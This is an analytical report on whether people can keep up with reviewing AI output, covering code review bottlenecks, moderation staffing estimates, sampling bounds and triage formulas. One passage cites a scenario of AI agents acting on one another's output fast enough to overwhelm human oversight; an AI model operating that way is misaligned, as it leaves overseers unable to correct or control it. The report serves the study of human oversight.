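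These findings can be consistent with Chen and Stratton's. If reviewers spend as long on each line as before, but more of the lines are subtly wrong or their authors can't explain them, the same effort will feel inadequate. The survey also relied on memory and had a 9% response rate, and struggling developers may have been more likely to respond.

Open-source projects show a different pattern. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers at 103 projects before and after AI agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers at projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. That may be right, but some developers in the comparison group could have been using AI privately, in which case the comparison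 would hide part of AI's effect. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by going back a year.

### AI reviewers have not cleared the queue

AI review tools are already common. Chen and Stratton found that 79.1% of the firms they studied had adopted them, yet people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had used AI for review. Of those asked, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse. On speed, 68% thought it had made their reviews faster and 11% thought it had made them slower.

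In the study, 56% of developers said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not, and none of the four measures of AI use or exposure was associated with less difficulty.

AI review may not be making the problem worse, because developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. They might have fallen even further behind without it. One interviewee built his own review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. A company could test whether AI review helps by giving the tool to a random half of its teams.

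AI comments also create work. When developers saw AI comments on a pull request, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant. More than half said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, so they still had to read the code. An AI reviewer saves less time if a person reads both the change and the AI's comments.

The time saved can be much greater when people stop reading the code. *Level Up!* cites He, Agarwal and colleagues' *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed a mid-sized company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The review load rose by a similar amount, and AI review largely replaced human review. Jellyfish reports that after it turned on an AI reviewer, 18 of its own engineers more than doubled the number of pull requests they completed. But they did not write more code, so they may have split the same work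 into smaller pull requests, which are easier to review.

### How one open-source project limits submissions

Open-source maintainers have less control over their workload than companies do, because anyone can send them a pull request. Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026).

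Lamb, who reviews changes for the project, used to feel that anyone who made the effort to learn the program and submit a change deserved a careful reply. Replying carefully to everyone stopped working when submissions took almost no effort. One account opened 12 pull requests in less than three hours. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take six hours, more than twice as long as submitting them took.

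The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. It asks AI agents to submit changes only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers now close pull requests more readily when their authors ignore comments or reply with unedited AI output. The project also moved automatic tests of outside contributions to the contributors' own GitHub accounts. Before this change, tests took more than seven hours to start on some days.

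These rules move some triage from maintainers to contributors, who must choose what matters most to them. They don't limit the total number of submissions, because the cap applies to each account and the number of new accounts has grown. Lamb says the number of open pull requests is still climbing. According to Ronacher's essay *the final bottleneck*, the open-source project Pi takes a stricter approach and automatically closes submissions from people it doesn't already trust. That would protect reviewers' time but make it harder for a project to find its next reviewers among strangers.

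Some of DataFusion's maintainers seem to have started approving changes simply because an AI agent had approved them. Lamb now looks through approved pull requests before they are merged and asks for changes much more often. In one case, the first version had more than 1,200 lines of tests and code that were hard to check. The merged version had 191 lines and clearly showed how the program's behaviour would change.

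### Replacing line-by-line reading

If people can't read all the code, they could stop trying and rely on tests and AI reviewers. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents can already do everything code review is for: find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its program is changing. In his view, requiring people to review AI-written code gives an appearance of safety while making them the next bottleneck. He thinks the drawbacks of this requirement already outweigh its benefits for routine changes.

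There is a good practical case for relying on tests and AI reviewers. A test can run again after every later change, whereas a person usually reads a change once. An AI reviewer can examine every line of a huge pull request without getting tired, while many human reviewers admit to being less thorough than they would like. Programmers can also check small, clear tests of what a program should do much faster than the code that does it, as the 191-line version at DataFusion suggests.

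Organizations differ in how much they rely on human review. The software company Assembled began by automatically approving pull requests that changed only tests, according to its *Code review bottlenecks*. This worked, but only a handful of pull requests qualified each week, so the company built an automated reviewer for other low-risk changes. A Place for Mom, which built a software platform with AI agents, uses a ten-stage AI review process. Its team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them, according to AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*. According to Newman and colleagues, StrongDM, another software company, tells its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the Debian project require human review of every pull request.

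The main objection is that code can pass every test and still be a mistake. Lamb often sees AI-written changes that are technically correct but solve the wrong problem, solve one that nobody has, or fix a symptom but not its cause. If an AI agent misunderstands a request and then writes its own tests, they will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A second AI system may help, but it could miss the same problems as the first. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees also complained of AI-written tests that checked nothing useful.

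This suggests that reviewers should spend their time on what a change is for and how it fits the rest of the program, and leave more of the line-by-line checking to machines. In the survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had already shifted towards these questions, and 14% disagreed. But reviewers need to know the program well to answer them, and some learn it by reading other people's changes. One interviewee was reluctant to let his review agent run unattended because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

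In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure covers more than review, and people may also have reviewed some of the other 12%.

The number of changes merged at A Place for Mom does not measure how many faults got through review. A company could compare its AI and human reviewers by planting errors in code and counting how many each catches. Some of the planted errors should be changes that work exactly as written but solve the wrong problem, since tests are least likely to catch those.

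## Estimates of how much AI output people can review

People can't read everything that a large AI service produces. Reading every ChatGPT reply once, even at the pace of a fast social media moderator, would take more than three million people working every day. More limited goals require far less reading. A few hundred hours of reading can show that errors are rare, and in one simulation, moderators who saw about 6% of tweets could prevent most exposure to hate speech.

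### The capacity inequality

*Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper about fields such as patent examination and court filings, starts from a simple condition. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If 10,000 outputs a day need a minute each, the team needs about 167 hours a day. With only 100 hours, it can review 60% of them properly or give each one 36 seconds instead of 60.

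Reviewers tend to be more lenient when they have less time per item. The paper cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

Managers may not notice when reviewers miss more errors, because the number of errors found can stay the same. Let V be the number of outputs reviewed, p the share with an error, and d the chance that a reviewer catches one. On average, the team finds Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those, so they find 400 and miss 100. If output doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they still find 400 but miss 600.

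The inequality leaves out most of the coordination costs that review teams face. A fuller version is

V × f × (k × t + e × x) ≤ N × H × (1 − o)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Outputs per day | 10,000 |
| f | Coverage, the share that people review | 100% |
| k | Redundancy, the number of reviewers per item | 2 |
| t | Time for one reading | 1 minute |
| e | Share of items that reviewers escalate | 5% |
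| x | Expert time per escalated item | 10 minutes |
| H | Working hours per person per day | 6 |
| o | Share of working time that goes to other coordination, such as training and calibration | 25% |
| N | People on duty | 93 |

If each item were read once, with no escalation or other coordination, the team would need 28 people. In the example, each item takes 2.5 minutes instead of one, and each person has 4.5 hours a day for review instead of six, so the team needs 93 people. At least 19 must be experts, because escalated items take 83 hours a day. These figures include no spare capacity for busy periods, and small or split pools especially need that capacity.

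As long as k, e and o stay the same, a company that doubles its output needs twice as many reviewers, which may be expensive. The amount it can review has a hard limit only if coordination takes up a larger share of each person's time as the team grows.

### A staffing estimate for Twitter

The most detailed published estimate of this kind comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They started with nearly every public tweet from 24 hours in September 2022, 375 million including retweets. They then took a sample of 540,000 original tweets in eight languages, and three native speakers of its language judged each tweet against Twitter's rules on hateful conduct.

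On average across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than harmless ones, but scams and adult content much more often.

The researchers then tested whether AI could do better without human help. No system they tried could catch most hate speech without flagging many harmless tweets, partly because ordinary insults look so similar to hate speech. This made the systems too unreliable to remove tweets automatically, but the best ones ranked tweets well enough to be useful for triage. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that these systems scored as most likely to be hateful.

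In the simulation, moderators worked down a ranking that combined the AI's score with how many likes, replies and shares a tweet received in its first ten minutes. The number of tweets they could review each day was

M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators, r is the number of tweets each one reads per hour, h is the length of the shift, and k is the number of people who read each tweet. The researchers set r at 100, h at eight hours and k at three. The reading speed is at the upper end of the usual range that Barrett reported for Facebook moderators. A thousand moderators could therefore settle about 267,000 tweets a day.

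In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) reported its number of moderators by language. The researchers assumed that these moderators spent 31% of their time on hate speech, which was its share of manual decisions in 2024. At that staffing level, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with figures. Protection would have been fairly good in English, French and German, but almost absent in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

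| Target, with three readings per tweet | Moderators needed | Cost, all eight languages | Cost, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate speech | 21,665 | 7.9% of revenue | 1.3% of revenue |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% of revenue | 8.2% of revenue |

Preventing people from seeing hateful tweets takes less work than finding every one, because most hateful tweets attract little attention. Two-thirds received no response in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% received 80% of all responses.

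The study's figures imply that people posted about 98 million original tweets a day in the eight languages. The 21,665 moderators would review 5.8 million of them, or about 6%. Having three people read every tweet would take about 367,000 moderators, so the AI ranking cuts the work by a factor of 17.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate speech reflects "resource allocation, not technical limits". Their case is strong for English and German. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost far less than the largest fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, which is 10% of global revenue. In German it would cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law that applied at the time. The cost for all languages, 7.9% of revenue, is also below the British limit, but the difference is not statistically significant. It is above the 6% limit in the EU's Digital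 Services Act.

Arabic tweets required at least ten times as many moderators as German tweets for a similar result, partly because the AI ranked the Arabic tweets less well. A company could therefore spend money on either more moderators or a better ranking.

Some of the simulation's assumptions probably make review look more effective than it would be in practice. The ranking uses each tweet's attention in its first ten minutes, and the simulation counts that same attention as the exposure that review prevents. A real platform would have to predict later attention from early attention. The simulation also assumes that moderators act in time and never overlook hate speech in the tweets they review.

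### Does any cost rise with team size?

In the simulation, the cost per moderator doesn't rise as the team grows, because the supplement calculates total cost as the number of moderators multiplied by their hours and hourly wage. Using one reader per tweet instead of three cuts the all-language cost to exactly a third, and doubling the reading speed halves it. If both changes were realistic, preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue.

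The main text calls the cost estimate an upper bound because three people read each tweet, at a pace the researchers consider cautious. The supplement calls it a lower bound because it covers only wages, not management, training or other overhead. The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on whether the extra readers and cautious pace raise it more than the missing overhead lowers it.

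The study's own labelling involved work that the simulation leaves out. Annotators discussed tweets on which no two of them agreed, and the lead author checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful. Each batch of 2,500 tweets also contained four seeded examples, and an annotator who missed any of them had to redo the whole batch, which would take 25 hours at the simulation's reading speed. In one part of the analysis, only 103 of the 423 tweets with at least one vote for hate speech had all three votes, so a real team would have to settle many disagreements.

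A modest fixed overhead would change the all-language result. If moderators spent 21% of their time on coordination, the cost would rise from 7.9% to 10% of revenue, the British limit. For English, coordination would have to take up 87% of moderators' time to raise the cost to 10%.

An overhead that rises with headcount could make the target impossible. Suppose every thousand people on the team add one percentage point to the share of time each member spends on coordination. The number of moderators needed, N, then satisfies

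N × (1 − N / 100,000) = 21,665

which gives about 31,700 moderators and a cost of 11.6% of revenue. If each thousand people added 1.2 points instead, output would peak at the equivalent of about 20,800 moderators with no coordination to do. No team could then reach the target, however much the company spent. This is the same kind of peak that appears in Gunther's universal scalability law.

These percentages are invented, and the second case assumes that moderators coordinate across all eight languages. If each language had a separate team, the same 1.2-point rate would raise the number of English moderators needed only from 1,130 to about 1,150. Eight teams of equal size would need only 3 or 4% more people in total. The increase would probably be greater than that, because the Arabic team would be much larger than most of the others. The conclusion that money is the main obstacle is therefore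 strongest if moderators can work in separate teams.

Wages affect the cost of review at least as much as coordination does. The researchers adjusted a US wage of $20 an hour to local prices, which gave $4.53 for Arabic and $5.88 for Turkish. The total for all languages implies an average wage of about $6.30 an hour. If every reviewer earned $20 an hour, preventing 80% of exposure would cost about 25% of revenue.

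A company would have to fill each of the 21,665 moderator positions for eight hours every day of the year. An employee who works 1,800 hours a year can cover only about 60% of a position, so the company would need roughly 35,000 people.

### How many people could read every ChatGPT reply?

No AI company publishes enough information for a similar estimate of its chatbot, but a rough calculation is possible. According to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, OpenAI's latest official figure is more than 2.5 billion user messages a day. The number may well be higher now. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people tend to use it more often over time.

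The calculation assumes one reply per message and eight hours of reading a day. It starts with the Twitter study's rate of 100 items an hour, or 36 seconds each. That is very fast for AI replies, which are often much longer than tweets and sometimes contain images (7.8% of ChatGPT messages involve multimedia). The table therefore includes a slower case of 15 minutes per reply, the time limit one of Google's raters had for about 500 words. The 30% for coordination is an assumption. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

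| Assumptions | People on duty to read all replies | To read 1% | To read 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader per reply, 100 replies an hour, no coordination | 3.1 million | 31,250 | 313 |
| 30% of working time goes to coordination | 4.5 million | 44,600 | 446 |
| Three people read each reply | 13.4 million | 134,000 | 1,340 |
| Each reading takes 15 minutes | 335 million | 3.3 million | 33,500 |

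To cover weekends and holidays, the company would have to employ about 1.6 times as many people as the table shows. The 15,000 reviewers Facebook had in 2020 could read about 0.3% of ChatGPT's replies under the assumptions that make review fastest.

If a reviewer is paid $20 an hour and reads 100 replies an hour, each reading costs 20 cents. Reading every reply once would cost $500 million a day, or about $180 billion a year. Reading 1% would cost $1.8 billion a year, and reading 0.01% about $18 million.

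Careful reading affects these totals more than coordination does. If reviewers spend 30% of their time on coordination, the number of people needed rises by 43%, and having three people read each output triples it. Spending 15 minutes on each output instead of 36 seconds multiplies it by 25. A company that knows only how many reviewers it has could therefore badly misjudge how much they can check.

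Coordination could still set the limit for a single large team. If each thousand people added 1.2 percentage points to everyone's coordination time, as in the Twitter example, the team could never read more than about 0.7% of replies. Separate teams could read more in total, but they might gradually adopt different standards.

### Why hiring may only delay an overload

The load can grow quickly. AI companies often measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In October 2025, Google (2025) reported that its models processed 7 billion tokens a minute for customers who connected to them directly. The figure rose to about 22 billion by July 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By late October it was nearly 32 billion, about 4.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

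*Flow-by-Flow* includes a formula for how much time extra reviewers would buy. If the load grows by a share g each year and a company multiplies its review capacity by K once, it delays the overload by

ln K / ln(1 + g)

years. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. If the need for review grew as fast as Google's token traffic, doubling it would buy about five and a half months, and even a tenfold increase would buy only 18 months.

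Token counts probably overstate the growth in material that people need to review. Models process many tokens that nobody would review, such as documents that customers submit and the intermediate steps of an AI agent's work. In Chen and Stratton's data, software firms that adopted agents produced 44% more lines of code, a much smaller rise than in token counts. Google's token counts also can't keep growing at their recent rate forever. *Flow-by-Flow* itself describes the capacity inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

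The total volume is nevertheless far more than people could read. Earlier in 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year, reading all of it would take more than a billion full-time readers.

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that institutions should limit what enters review instead of relying on hiring, because a limit changes how fast the load grows. DataFusion's cap on open pull requests is one example. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 limiting the number of claims per application, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

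A limit also makes less sense when most of the output doesn't need review. Slight errors in much of what a chatbot writes do no harm, and the person who asked can often judge the answer. Reid and colleagues describe a harder case, where AI agents act on one another's output and overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene. In that case, it may matter more to limit how many actions agents can take without approval.

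### What a random sample can show

A company can learn how often its system fails without reading most of the output. Suppose a share p of outputs are bad and reviewers check n outputs chosen at random. The chance that all n are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

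When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The number of reviews needed doesn't depend on how many outputs the system produces. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies are bad takes about 30,000 reviews that find no bad replies, whether the system writes a million replies a day or 2.5 billion. A small team can do this work, so coordination costs need not grow with the service.

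The formula assumes that reviewers notice every bad output they see. If they catch only 70%, the sample has to be larger:

3 / (0.7 × 0.0001) ≈ 43,000

| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews if reviewers catch everything | Clean reviews if they catch 70% | Hours for the larger sample, at 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 | 43 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43,000 | 430 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.3 million | 43,000 |

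Reviewing the sample in the last row would take one person about 24 years. Random sampling is therefore practical for fairly rare errors but a poor way to rule out extremely rare disasters.

Reviewers may also catch far fewer than 70% of rare errors. Players of the Airport Scanner game missed 73% of the rarest items. If reviewers missed errors at that rate, it would take about 111,000 reviews with no errors found to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. A company can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, but only for the kinds of error it thinks to plant. Reviewing a larger sample won't reveal errors that reviewers can't recognise.

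Reviewers will flag at least one output in most large samples. If they wrongly reject even 1% of good outputs, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 300 false alarms, and someone has to review every flagged output again. If one flagged output turns out to be a real error, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The company would then need about 47,000 reviews to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

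A single overall rate can also hide a serious problem in one language or type of task. Testing 50 languages separately to the same standard would take 1.5 million reviews, or about eight years of full-time work for one person at 100 reviews an hour. Reviewers would also have to check a new sample for each new model.

The total number of outputs matters again if the company wants to limit the number of errors instead of the rate. Suppose it will accept no more than B bad outputs a day out of V. The acceptable rate is then B / V, and the sample it needs is

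n = 3V / B

At 2.5 billion replies a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means 250,000 bad replies. If volume grew tenfold and the company still wanted no more than 250,000 bad replies a day, it would need to rule out an error rate above 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 reviews that find no bad replies. This supports the point in *Flow-by-Flow* that what matters in high-stakes fields is the absolute number of serious failures.

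Random sampling also stops very few individual errors. If reviewers read 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies, they would see about 25 of those 250,000 bad ones, usually after the user had read them. The sample helps only if the company acts on what it learns, for example by retraining the model or withdrawing a feature.

### Choosing what to review under a fixed budget

Triage can stop more errors than random sampling with the same number of reviewers. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a way to score it. An AI system judges every comment, people review a fixed share α, and the AI's verdict stands for the rest. If reviewers are always right, then

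combined accuracy = AI accuracy + α × review efficiency

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the AI had judged wrongly.

Suppose the AI is right about 9,600 of 10,000 comments, and people review 500. If the AI was wrong about 200 of those 500, review efficiency is 40%, and combined accuracy rises from 96% to 98%. The other 200 errors are among the 9,500 comments that nobody reviews. A random sample of 500 comments would include only about 20 errors.

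Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing comments. A common method sends people the comments that the AI considers most toxic. The alternative sends them the comments about which the AI is least certain, using

uncertainty = q × (1 − q)

where q is the AI's estimate of the chance that a comment is toxic. This score is highest when q is 50%.

| AI's estimate | Truth | Toxicity score | Uncertainty score | Result when reviewers have little time |
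|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Harmless | 0.98 | 0.02 | Ranking by toxicity corrects the error, but ranking by uncertainty doesn't |
| 45% | Toxic | 0.45 | 0.25 | Ranking by uncertainty corrects the error, but ranking by toxicity may not |
| 2% | Toxic | 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither ranking corrects the error |

The researchers trained AI models on comments from Wikipedia discussions, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. They varied the share of comments that people could review from 0.1% to 20%. Ranking comments by uncertainty helped the combined system separate toxic from harmless comments and raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. Changing the ranking method helped more than choosing a better AI model.

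When people could review more comments, ranking by toxicity became more efficient than ranking by uncertainty at finding AI errors, especially on the news sites, but its overall results were still worse. Ranking by toxicity mainly keeps harmless comments from being wrongly removed, while ranking by uncertainty treats wrongful removals and missed toxic comments more evenly. A platform that cares most about free expression might reasonably prefer to rank by toxicity.

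Neither method helps when the AI is confident that a toxic comment is harmless. The comment goes to the bottom of the queue and stays online unless someone reports it. Uncertainty ranking can also miss harmless comments that the AI is confident are toxic. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that models may be overconfident about particular dialects or words that a minority group has reclaimed, so the same people could repeatedly have harmless posts removed without human review.

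Confident errors may become more common when the material changes. One standard model gave a random toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one 97% of the time on Wikipedia, but only 78% of the time on news sites. Yet its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, because toxic comments were much rarer on the news sites. A company that monitored only accuracy would think its triage had improved. The models date from 2021 and today's are far better, but accuracy could still mislead a company in this way whenever its users or its AI system change.

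The researchers also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. If reviewers are wrong about a share ε of the comments they see, the formula becomes

combined accuracy = AI accuracy + α × (review efficiency − ε)

In the example, reviewers with a 10% error rate would raise accuracy to 97.5% instead of 98%. If the AI improved and was wrong about only 5% of the reviewed comments, the same reviewers would lower accuracy. The formula counts every mistake equally, so they could still be worth having if they caught the most harmful errors.

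A company can learn about confident errors by checking some items at random. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 of 10,000 items a day. It could choose 900 with triage and 100 at random from the remaining 9,100. After 30 days it would have checked 3,000 of these low-ranked items. If reliable reviewers found no errors in them, the error rate among low-ranked items would probably be below 1 in 1,000, which is about nine errors a day. The checks would also give the AI new verdicts to learn from, as in Lykouris and Weng's simulation, but each would replace the review of an item ranked as more likely to need it.
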